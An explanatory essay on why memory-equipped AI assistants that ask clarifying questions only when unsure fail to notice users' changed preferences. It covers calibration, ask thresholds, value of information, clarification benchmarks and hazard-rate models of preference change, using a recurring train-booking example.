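# Why agents that ask only when unsure miss changed preferences

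## Stored preferences, confidence and the ways a preference changes

An AI assistant with memory carries information about its user from one task to the next, so she doesn't have to repeat herself. Most current assistants of this kind run on a large language model, a system that reads and produces text. Many also act for the user by ordering, booking or sending things, and these are called agents. If the user's request and the agent's memory together leave her wishes unclear, the agent can ask a clarifying question before it acts. Agents usually decide whether to ask based on their own uncertainty. But people change their minds, and an agent can be very sure of a preference its user no longer has.

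Suppose an assistant books a user's train every Monday. Last year she told it that she likes the 7 a.m. departure, she took that train for weeks, and the assistant stored "prefers the 7 a.m. train". Then her daughter starts at a nursery that opens at 8, so the 7 a.m. train no longer works for her. On Sunday evening she sends her usual request, "Book my train for tomorrow." A wrong booking is a loss of 10 units to her (the fare, the rebooking, a missed meeting), and answering a question is a loss of 1. If the assistant is 95% sure she wants the 7 a.m. train, it estimates the expected loss from booking without asking as 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units. That is less than the loss from asking, so it books the 7 a.m. train, and it does the same the next Sunday.

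The units are invented, but questions do burden users. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, built a test in which personal agents must decide when to clarify, when to confirm and when to act. They start from the premise that repeated questions and needless confirmations wear users down even when the agent completes the task correctly. An assistant that asked about the train every week would avoid relying on stale information, but it probably wouldn't be worth having.

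### How an assistant stores a preference

A stored preference is a record the agent keeps of what a user wants and reuses in later tasks. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, reads the relevant part of its memory $M_t$, and chooses an action; afterwards it updates the memory:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

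Here $R$ is the reading step, $g_t$ is the agent's current goals, $\pi$ is the rule that picks the action, and $U$ is the update, which takes in the feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any reward signal $r_t$. In the train example, $x_t$ is the Sunday message, $R$ returns "prefers the 7 a.m. train", $\pi$ books it, and $U$ may add a note that the booking went through. Because the agent's later actions depend on what it wrote down after earlier ones, a single bad entry can spoil many later steps.

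Stored preferences are often conclusions drawn from a user's behaviour rather than the user's own words. In an example from Du, a user corrects the format of a date on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the assistant condenses the three corrections into one line, "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". The line is short and easy to reuse, but it omits when the user made the corrections and how many there were.

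Products record memories in different ways. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory, the first version (April 2024) wrote notes only during a conversation and only on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that builds a picture of the user from past chats, and the 2026 system uses an improved version of that process. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a simpler system in which memories are files that developers can export and manage, with a log of which agent and session each memory came from.

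Agents also read stored preferences selectively. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when the context is likely to improve the answer. In an example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a user's earlier remark that she likes Thai food may affect the reply when she later asks about lunch. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) mentions systems that read even less often, retrieving memories only once, at the start of a task.

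Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, complain that existing memory systems keep what a user said or did and leave out three things: how strong the evidence for a claim is, which situations it covers, and whether something the user did later has overturned it. Their own system writes each belief with four fields. For the train, such a record might read:

`prefers the 7 a.m. train | evidence: messages 12, 19, 26 | scope: Monday trips to the office | status: active`

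This is a clear improvement on a bare sentence, since an agent can now tell a settled habit from a remark the user made once. However, the status field changes when a later interaction supersedes or withdraws the claim, so "active" means only that nothing in the history has overturned the preference, and the user may no longer have it.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability the agent assigns to a belief being true now. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the beliefs an agent holds at 90%, 90% are true. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for perfect calibration as

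$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence in its prediction. If a model makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be right.

For a stored preference, $\hat{Y}$ is what the record contains and $Y$ is what the user wants at the moment of acting. Suppose an assistant holds 100 preferences, each with 95% confidence. When it recorded them, 95 were true, so its confidence was perfectly calibrated. Half a year later, its users have dropped 15 of those 95, and the 5 wrong ones are still wrong, so 80 are true. If the assistant still assigns 95% to each, it is overconfident by 15 points. The standard methods for correcting miscalibration do not cover this case. Those that Guo and colleagues review adjust a model's confidence using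 held-out examples, and they assume that later cases come from the same distribution.

Good calibration on a test also doesn't show that a model will be well calibrated about preferences that change. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and had each model state the probability that its answer was right. They scored the results with the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing blindly among four options and stating 25% each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, which means they had a fair idea of when they were right, while five of the 15 models did worse than blind guessing. But the answers to these questions don't change. The fifth word of Chapter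 Seven of a Harry Potter novel will be the same next year. A model that is well calibrated on such questions may still be badly calibrated about a commuter's habits, which can change.

### Errors the agent suspects and errors it does not

Suppose a new user asks the assistant for a train to Leeds without giving a time. The assistant has no record of her habits, but it can detect that something is missing. Clarifying questions are a good fit for unclear requests like this. *Is That Clear?* (2026) studied experimentally how such questions affect people's interactions with an assistant. Every question concerned a preference that the scenario had left open and that could change the recommendation, such as whether a buyer wants to install a smart lock herself.

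The Sunday message in the running example also lacks a departure time, but here the assistant fills the gap with the stored preference. By the time it is ready to book, it has a destination, a date and an hour. Memory is meant to clarify unclear requests in this way, but here it leads to an error because "prefers the 7 a.m. train" has become a stale belief, meaning a stored belief that was true when the agent recorded it and is no longer true. The assistant doesn't ask about the time because nothing appears to be missing.

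Sam Illingworth, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes a similar real case in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (2026). He had told a research tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work. Much of the most useful material in his field then began to appear as preprints and as white papers from AI companies, and the tool filtered it out for months. He saw no error message, and he didn't notice the missing papers because he didn't know they existed. Colleagues kept emailing him work that the tool should have caught, and eventually he read the memory file. This is one man's anecdote, but the tool was following its instruction exactly, so checking whether it did so would not have revealed the problem.

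In machine learning, a known unknown is a case the agent may get wrong and is unsure about, while an unknown unknown is a case it gets wrong while confident that it is right. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an image classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour separates the training pictures perfectly, so the classifier learns to rely on it and then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. The paper lists the passage of time among the reasons why the cases a model meets can differ from the ones it learned from. It also discusses active learning, in which a model chooses the examples for which it requests the true answer. Active learning methods built for known unknowns cannot discover unknown unknowns, because the model is confident about those cases.

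Current models can be rather good at recognising gaps in their knowledge. *ConfidenceBench* included a group of questions about facts that no model could have learned, such as the colour of a particular street kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, and the models mostly gave a confidence of 25%, the level of a guess. In the case of the 7 a.m. train, an assistant has no such gap to notice, because it learned the preference correctly.

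If an agent asks questions only when it is unsure, those questions can correct only the errors it already suspects, which don't include the errors created by a change in what the user wants.

Some errors look like staleness but have other causes. The agent may have misread the user from the start, so its belief was never true. Or the preference may still hold but not fit the occasion. *PairPref* (2026) tests this second case by keeping a preference and a request fixed while varying the circumstances. If the user still likes the 7 a.m. train but has a dentist's appointment at 8 this Monday, the assistant should book a later train once and leave the record unchanged. It should retire the record once the nursery starts.

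### Three kinds of change

What an agent can do about a stale belief depends on how much evidence of the change reaches it.

The easiest change to handle is one the user states outright, such as when she writes that she no longer wants the 7 a.m. train. The agent has to find the old entry, mark it as superseded and act on the new one. ChatGPT's users can help by telling it that something it remembers is out of date, or by correcting the entry themselves. Weaker models still sometimes return the old preference. In one dialogue from *When Context Changes* (2026), a user switches her preferred learning style from visual to reading, and a later message mentions "visual" again, explicitly as an earlier choice that is no longer current. When asked for the latest preference, the small model Qwen2.5-7B still answered "visual". Across the test it returned old values 14.8% of the time, and 36.7% when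 the historical mention was closer to the question. GPT-4o, a larger model and by now an old one, returned none in either arrangement, so more capable models seem mostly to avoid this problem.

An implicit change is one that the user's words imply but never state. She might ask for packed-lunch ideas and mention that her daughter starts nursery next week and that it opens at 8, but say nothing about trains. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents notice outdated memories, gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The question doesn't mention commuting, but it should change the next commute plan. Bookkeeping doesn't help here, because the user never states a new value to record. The agent must infer which of its stored beliefs are called into question by each thing the user says. If it does, it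 may at least become unsure, and an ordinary clarifying question can then resolve the doubt.

Life events change preferences often enough to matter. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event might affect, before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. That is a demanding standard, so smaller shifts were presumably more common. The study also gave two recent models all the relevant conversations from simulated histories in which a life event altered a preference, and tested whether they could pick the reply that suited the user now. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon.

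Some preferences change without leaving any trace the agent can see. The user may have gone off early mornings, or her office may have moved its Monday meeting to 10, and she has had no reason to tell the assistant. Careful reading can't detect such a change, and a calendar helps only with records that contain a date. OpenAI's newer memory can revise a note that the user is going to Singapore in July into a note that she went, and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's figures for accuracy over time as 52.2% in 2025 and 75.1% in 2026. But "Prefers the 7 a.m. train" has no end date to check against. The remedy has to be a recheck, in which the agent tests a stored belief even though it is confident in it. It can ask the user, or offer another train and see what she picks. Most of the time the preference will be intact,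 and the unit used on the recheck will only have confirmed it.

Whether a change is implicit or traceless depends partly on what the agent can access. ChatGPT can draw on connected apps such as Gmail, so an email from the nursery confirming the opening hours could be evidence for an assistant with that access but not for one without it. Wider access would turn some traceless changes into implicit ones, but would give the user somewhat less privacy. It would help little when a user has simply gone off early mornings, since people rarely mention that in an email.

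## How an agent decides whether to ask

The assistant that booked the 7 a.m. train weighed the expected loss from a wrong booking against the cost of a question. The same comparison gives a general rule. Let $p$ be the agent's confidence that a stored preference still holds, $L$ the user's loss if the agent acts on the preference and it no longer holds, and $c$ the cost to her of answering a question. If the agent acts without asking, she loses nothing with probability $p$ and $L$ with probability $1-p$, so the expected loss is $(1-p)L$. If it asks, she pays $c$ and then gets the right train. Asking is better when

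$$(1-p)L > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

The ask threshold is $1 - c/L$. If a wrong booking means a loss of 10 units and a question means a loss of 1, the threshold is 0.9, so an assistant that is 95% sure should book and one that is 85% sure should ask. The threshold rises with the loss from a wrong booking. If that loss is 100 units, the assistant needs to be 99% sure before it acts, and if it is no greater than the loss from a question, asking is never worthwhile.

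This rule dates back to a result that Chow published in 1970 for programs that sort cases into categories, which Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) restate in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and $\lambda$ for declining to answer, the program should answer only when the probability of its best label is at least $1-\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = c/L$ gives the threshold for asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites Horvitz's design principles for interactive systems, which recommend using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties while taking its drawbacks into account.

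The derivation assumes that the agent always chooses correctly once the user answers. If the agent still has a probability $e$ of choosing wrongly after asking, the expected loss from asking is $c + eL$, and the threshold falls to $1 - c/L - e$. In the train example, $e = 0.05$ gives a threshold of 0.85.

It also assumes that a mistake is final. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that a user can often correct the agent after it has acted. If she notices the wrong booking on Sunday night and can change it for 2 units, $L$ is 2 and the threshold is only 0.5. In their experiments on ambiguous questions, an agent that took this into account asked less when a simulated user could correct it afterwards. That is sensible if the user will notice the mistake in time, but if she finds out on the platform,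 $L$ is still 10.

### The value of a question depends on the belief it would test

Suppose the assistant estimates $p = 0.98$ but the true probability is 0.58. A modest rate of change can produce this gap in the months after the assistant writes the record. The assistant calculates an expected loss of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 units from booking, which is less than the 1 unit lost by asking, so it books. The true expected loss is 0.42 × 10 = 4.2 units. Across 100 users in this position, 42 get a train they don't want, and the total loss is 420 units. The assistants' estimates add up to a loss of only 20 units, and asking every user would have lost 100.

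The formula works here, since an agent using $p = 0.58$ would ask. But the agent has to get $p$ from its outdated belief, and more elaborate versions of the rule have the same problem.

The standard general version uses the value of information, meaning the improvement in a decision that the agent can expect from learning something first. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability the agent gives to each possible user intent $\theta$, and $U(\theta, a)$ the benefit of action $a$ if that intent is the true one. Acting now is worth

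$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

The agent then considers each answer $y$ the user might give to a question $q$. It works out what it would believe after hearing that answer, written $b_y$, and how well it could act on the new belief. The value of the question is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b),$$

and the agent asks if this exceeds $c$.

In the train example there are two possible intents, that she still wants the 7 a.m. or that she wants a later train, and the question is "Do you still want the 7 a.m.?" Either answer lets the assistant book correctly, so the expected loss falls from $(1-p)L$ before asking to zero after. The value of the question is therefore $(1-p)L$, which recovers the simple rule. This is 0.2 units at $p = 0.98$ and 4.2 at $p = 0.58$.

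The belief $b$ enters every term, including the forecast of what the user will say. In the system Dong and colleagues built, the model estimates the chance of each answer by averaging over its current belief. An agent that is 98% sure the user wants the 7 a.m. train therefore forecasts a 98% chance that the user will say so, and it places little value on asking because the answer seems so predictable. Only 58% of the users it is this sure about would say yes, but the agent could learn that only by asking them.

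REVOIR, a system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, makes this forecast by simulation. It draws a possible intent from its current belief, has a language model play a user with that intent, and checks how much the reply would improve the outcome. This works well when the belief is roughly right. In a test of household tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk in an omelette, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. But if an agent is 98% sure that the user still wants the 7 a.m. train and simulates five users from that belief, all five will want that train about nine times in ten.

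Both systems look only one step ahead, which makes them somewhat too reluctant to ask about stored preferences. An answer about the train would also help next Monday. If the assistant would otherwise repeat the same mistake for ten weeks, the loss is closer to 100 units than 10, so the confidence needed to act without asking rises to 0.99, and an agent with confidence of 0.98 should ask once. Counting future use helps, but an agent with confidence of 0.995 would still act without asking, and its confidence could be just as wrong.

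People seem to follow a similar rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) model the choice with expected regret, the amount a person stands to lose by acting now rather than with full information. This is mathematically equal to the value of a question that removes all doubt. In one of their experiments, 120 people read scenarios such as a friend asking for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to give various responses. Going from no uncertainty to a little raised the rating for a clarifying question by about 20 points, and more uncertainty did not raise it further. Making a mistake more serious raised it by about 4 points. An assistant with a stored departure time is much like someone in the kitchen with one cabinet, because it can see only one thing to do.

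### What triggers a question in practice

Calculating the value of every possible question takes many calls to a model, so researchers often use simpler signals.

The simplest method is for the agent to report how confident it is and ask if that number falls below a fixed cut-off. Dong and colleagues tested this against their own method in a guessing game where animals were worth 1 point each and medical diagnoses were worth 10. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the best cut-off was 0.9 when the penalty per question was 0.01, and 0.5 when it was 0.10. The ask threshold predicts that the best cut-off falls as the penalty rises, so a designer who fixes the cut-off in advance has to guess the penalty. Their value-of-information method matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions without any tuning. But at a penalty of 0.20 per question it scored −0.96, when an agent that never asked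 would have scored 0.

The entropy of a belief $b$ measures how spread out it is. It equals $-\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta)$, which is zero if the agent is certain and 1 bit if it is evenly split between two options. An agent can ask whenever entropy is above some level.

If the agent can't report its belief directly, it can sample several responses to the same request and see whether they agree. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, tested this with six models on 1,832 real search questions. Each model produced ten responses, read them, and then decided whether to answer, decline or ask. Without this step, the models asked or declined on only 3% of questions. With it, the two models they plotted mostly answered when the ten responses agreed, and asked or declined more often as the responses diverged. Baan and colleagues note that agreement reflects what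 is probable under the model, and that ten consistent responses can all be wrong. If the agent reads "prefers the 7 a.m. train" before each response, the ten responses are hardly independent, so their agreement is little evidence that the user still prefers that train.

Expected information gain is how much the agent expects an answer to reduce its entropy. It is useful for choosing which question to ask, but it ignores the stakes. If an assistant is completely unsure whether a user prefers the front or the back of the train, the answer would be very informative even if the booking doesn't allow a choice of carriage. This is one reason Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prefer the value of information. In their test with GPT-5.4-mini on ambiguous questions where the first answer was final, agents using information gain or an entropy cut-off came close to REVOIR in accuracy but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times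 as many questions.

The table shows how each signal would look to an assistant deciding whether to ask about the 7 a.m. train, at 0.98 confidence in the belief and at 0.58.

| Signal | Belief held at 0.98 | Belief held at 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 98% | 58% |
| Entropy | 0.14 bits | 0.98 bits |
| Chance that ten independent samples all agree | 82% | under 1% |
| Expected information gain | 0.14 bits | 0.98 bits |
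| Value of information | 0.2 units | 4.2 units |

All five signals would lead the agent to ask at 0.58 and to act at 0.98. Combining them doesn't help, since they are all calculated from the same belief and add no new evidence about the user.

Another approach is to train a model to recognise when it should ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) do this with a method named CIGAsk. One example of an ambiguous question is about a company's "operating loss carryforward", when the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. During training, the model gains 0.3 points if it asks for clarification on a question that annotators labelled ambiguous. It loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one. A separate reward measures how much the user's reply raised the probability of the right answer, which teaches the model to ask useful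 questions. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model never asked for clarification. Afterwards, it did so on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. A model trained with another method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases overall.

Models can learn to ask about missing information, but whether the same training would help with stale beliefs depends on the labels. An annotator who saw "Book my train for tomorrow" together with a record of the user's usual train would probably label the request clear, and CIGAsk would penalise the model for checking. It would reward checking only if the training data included users whose preferences had changed since the agent recorded them.

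### How memory removes the trigger

Matsnev (2026) observes in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that an agent may be unsure because the task is hard or because the request is vague, and that a single confidence score mixes the two. His prompt asks the model for two numbers before each step, its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request. The second number has three reference points: 0 if the goal fixes every relevant parameter, 0.5 if at least one is open and the user probably has an unstated preference about it, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask if this number is 0.5 or higher.

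He tested this on simulated online shopping and household chores, after removing details from half the tasks. A chore might become "put a mug somewhere", for example. Averaged over five models, the new prompt improved F1 for detecting vague chores by 73% over a single confidence score. F1 combines the share of the agent's questions that were warranted with the share of vague tasks it caught. On chores, 94% of GPT-5.1's questions were warranted, but it caught only 48% of the vague tasks.

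"Book my train for tomorrow" leaves the departure time open, so on this scale it should score 0.5 and the assistant should ask. Once the stored preference fills in the time, nothing is open and the score is 0. Matsnev's tests did not include stored preferences, but this result follows from how he defines the scale. If the agent scored only the user's message and ignored its memory, it would ask every Sunday. The scale has no level for a request where every parameter has a value but one may be out of date.

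There is some evidence that models ask fewer questions when given extra context. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, with and without relevant Wikipedia passages. The passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%. They also made models less likely to ask what the user meant, although the questions were just as ambiguous. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat supporting text as a sign that they can answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because stored preferences differ from encyclopedia articles and the models were fairly old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A stored preference might well have a stronger effect, since it is about the user and appears to answer the question the agent would ask.

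### How often models ask about ambiguous requests

Even without memory, models ask less than they should, often answering questions they could recognise as ambiguous. When Su and Cardie told models to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When the same models simply had to answer, they nearly always did, and none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of ambiguous questions.

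Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, found something similar in a task closer to an assistant's work. A person who could see a target pattern told a model which of 24 puzzle pieces to place and where, but only the model could see the pieces. "The pink piece" could describe several of them. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 on 16.7%, with GPT-5.5 in between. The model assigned its chosen action an average probability of 0.97, but only 53% of placements were right. These figures are close to the 0.98 and 0.58 in the train example, although the cause here was an unclear description rather than the passage of time.

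When Poelitz and colleagues separately asked the models to spread their belief over the candidate pieces, the answers were better calibrated. This elicited uncertainty rose as instructions became vaguer, but it barely changed when the set contained similar-looking pieces, even though such pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. That is a bad sign for catching stale preferences, because a preference such as "prefers the 7 a.m. train" can be out of date without being vague.

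The link between a model's confidence and its questions can also be weak. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) had models pick which of three small grids of coloured squares a person was describing. They first measured confidence as the share of five responses that agreed, then ran the task again with an instruction to ask if unsure. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked in 24% of rounds. Its average confidence was 87% in those rounds and 91% overall, so its questions had little to do with how sure it was. Only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task, and a human's answers didn't improve its accuracy. GPT-5-mini did better, asking in 13% of rounds, mostly hard ones. Without the option to ask, it had got 71% of those rounds right, compared with 91% overall.

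Newer models ask more, but still not often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked across the test, 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted and 53% were about something she had already said. Even when agents asked about an omitted requirement on the information tasks, they eventually met it in only 10 of 33 cases, so the chance $e$ of remaining wrong after a question was large here. In one failure, the agent asked which year the user meant and she said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024.

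Agents can fail many more tasks when they misjudge whether to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that agents need and measures whether they notice. Agents passed 75–89% of tasks when given complete information, but 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. In *LHAW* (2026), which removes details from long tasks, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, whereas Gemini models more often asked too little. More reasoning doesn't reliably help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once they raised its reasoning effort above the low setting.

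However, these tests use ambiguous requests, and none covers a case where the agent is confident in a belief that is no longer true. (The Memory-Clarification Boundary benchmark comes closer, since it concerns when agents verify what they remember.) A model could get a perfect score on all of these tests by asking whenever something is missing, and still book the 7 a.m. train based on an outdated preference. A low score is more informative, because a model that rarely asks when it can recognise a gap in the request seems unlikely to ask when its memory has filled the gap.

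### What kind of calibration the rule needs

Making the assistant's confidence accurate would help, because an assistant that held the belief at 0.58 would ask. But "accurate" has to mean something more specific here than the usual definition of calibration.

Suppose an assistant holds 200 stored preferences, each with a confidence of 0.92. Of the 100 recent ones, 99 are still true, and of the 100 old ones, 85 are. Overall, 184 of the 200 are true, or 92%, so the assistant is perfectly calibrated by the standard definition. Its confidence is above the threshold of 0.9, so it never asks. If it acts once on each preference, it makes 16 mistakes and the users lose 160 units. If it had asked about the old ones, the users would have lost 110 units, 100 from the questions and 10 from the one remaining mistake.

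Lin and colleagues recorded the confidence of agents built on four models during tasks of up to 50 steps. Pooling results over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task, and the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number did. A 50-step task differs from six months of someone's life, but in both settings a single calibration figure can look good even when the agent is badly overconfident about the cases where the most has changed.

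The rule requires that, for every group of beliefs the agent can tell apart (by age, by topic, or by what has happened since), its confidence is on the same side of $1 - c/L$ as the share of those beliefs that are true when it acts. This is less demanding than ordinary calibration because some errors don't change the decision. An agent that holds a belief at 0.75 when the right figure is 0.58 is off by 17 points, but it still correctly asks. An error of 3 points can matter more if it moves the confidence across the threshold, for example from 0.88 to 0.91. But the requirement is much harder to meet in another way, because the agent has to be right about old beliefs separately from new ones, and about whether they are true today.

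An agent that met this condition would not need a different rule. But to meet it, the agent has to know how often records like "prefers the 7 a.m. train" are wrong after six months or a year. The obvious way to find out is to ask some of the users, but an agent following the rule with a confidence of 0.98 would not ask any of them.

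## Why confidence in a stored preference does not fall as it ages

An assistant can reach a confidence of 0.98 by a sound calculation and keep it long after it should have dropped. Suppose a user has taken the 7 a.m. train on each of the last 49 Mondays. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for predicting the next case from past ones. It assumes that she chooses this train with some fixed but unknown probability, and that every value of that probability was equally likely before any evidence came in. If she has taken the train $s$ times out of $n$, the probability that she will want it next time is

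$$\frac{s+1}{n+2} = \frac{50}{51} \approx 0.98.$$

She then goes on leave for six months, during which the assistant sees none of her choices. The formula uses two counts and no date, so it gives the same 0.98 on the day she returns as it did on the day after her last trip.

The same is true of any learner that assumes a fixed preference. If $b_t(\theta)$ is the probability it gives to preference $\theta$ at time $t$, Bayes' rule updates it by

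$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto P(\text{evidence at } t \mid \theta)\; b_t(\theta).$$

When no evidence arrives, the first factor is the same for every $\theta$, so the belief doesn't change. This would be correct if the preference were fixed, since a fixed preference doesn't become less likely with age. But people's preferences change, and the learner is slow to adjust even when it gets evidence of the change. The user would have to take a later train five times before Laplace's rule put the probability of choosing the 7 a.m. train below the ask threshold of 0.9.

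### Adding a rate of change

The missing term is a hazard rate, the chance that a preference still held at the start of a period changes during it. Suppose the rate is 2% a week and that a user who drops a preference never returns to it. After $t$ weeks without evidence, the assistant's confidence should be

$$p_t = \frac{50}{51}\,(1-0.02)^t.$$

After 26 weeks this is 0.98 × 0.98²⁶, or about 0.58. It falls below the threshold of 0.9 in week 5, so for the last five months of her leave the assistant has been too confident to ask.

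The figure of 2% is an assumption, and the result depends on it:

| Assumed hazard rate per week | Confidence after 26 weeks | First week below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | never |
| 0.1% | 0.96 | 86 |
| 0.5% | 0.86 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.75 | 9 |
| 2% | 0.58 | 5 |

However, the assistant doesn't need to know the rate precisely. Any rate above about a third of 1% a week, or 16% a year, brings its confidence in this belief below the threshold within six months. A rough guess would be enough to make it ask on her return, whereas with a rate of zero it would never ask.

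An assistant can't learn how often a user's preferences change from her record alone. If the chance of a change were 2% each week, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no change in 49 weeks, so going that long without one is only weak evidence that her preferences are unusually stable. The assistant would need data from many users, including some whose preferences had changed.

### Fixed preferences in formal models of assistance

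The theory of helpful agents also commonly assumes that preferences are fixed. Much of that theory uses assistance games, in which a person and an assistant work for the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, and the assistant has to infer it from what she does. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) reports that most work on learning preferences assumes people act almost optimally on stationary preferences, which stay the same over time.

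Their own model relaxes this for a person who is still finding out what she likes. It resembles a row of slot machines with unknown average payoffs. In each round she suggests a machine, and the robot, which never sees the payoffs, decides which one to play. If she already knows her preferences, the robot can play whichever machine she has suggested most often, and its expected total loss stays finite. If she is still learning and always suggests the machine that has done best so far, there is a positive chance that the same policy makes them settle permanently on an inferior machine, because they get no more evidence about the others.

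Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this by occasionally trying every machine, at a rate that shrinks towards zero, as long as the person most often suggests the machine with the best results so far. But the shrinking rate makes sense only because the payoffs in their model never change, even though the person's knowledge of them does. If the best machine could change, a robot that tested the alternatives less and less often would take longer to discover later changes.

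*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) measured the effect of a wrong assumption of this kind. A simulated person moved around a small grid while learning how to reach rewards, and an observer tried to infer which of 25 possible sets of rewards she was pursuing. After 181 demonstrations, an observer that wrongly assumed her behaviour did not change over time gave the right set a probability barely above the 4% expected from guessing. Observers that allowed for learning mostly did much better, even when they got the details of her learning wrong. This is some evidence that a rough model of change is better than none, although here too the underlying reward stayed the same.

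*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which the person's preference can change in every round. The person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both then receive the reward. A strategy for the person maps each preference to an action, and a strategy for the assistant maps each of her actions to a response. The paper's algorithms eventually earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction.

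The assistant in that model doesn't need a stored preference, because the person's action in each round can signal what she wants in that round. A booking assistant gets no such signal from "Book my train for tomorrow", which is the same message whichever train the user wants, and she may never tell the assistant that it booked the wrong one. The model also fixes the sequence of preferences before play begins, so the assistant can't affect what the person comes to want. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits without that restriction.

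### Restoring doubt between observations

Engineers who track moving objects deal with a similar problem. A radar's last reading of an aircraft becomes less useful every second, even if it was perfectly accurate. The Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, handles this with process noise, an amount of uncertainty that it adds at every step to allow for movement it hasn't seen. Let $P$ be the variance of its current estimate, $Q$ the process noise and $R$ the variance of a single observation. At each step the filter computes

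$$P \leftarrow P + Q, \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad P \leftarrow (1-K)\,P.$$

The first operation happens even without an observation, while the other two require one. $K$ is the fraction of the gap between the observation and the estimate by which the filter moves the estimate. If the gap is 90 minutes and $K$ is 0.5, the estimate moves by 45 minutes.

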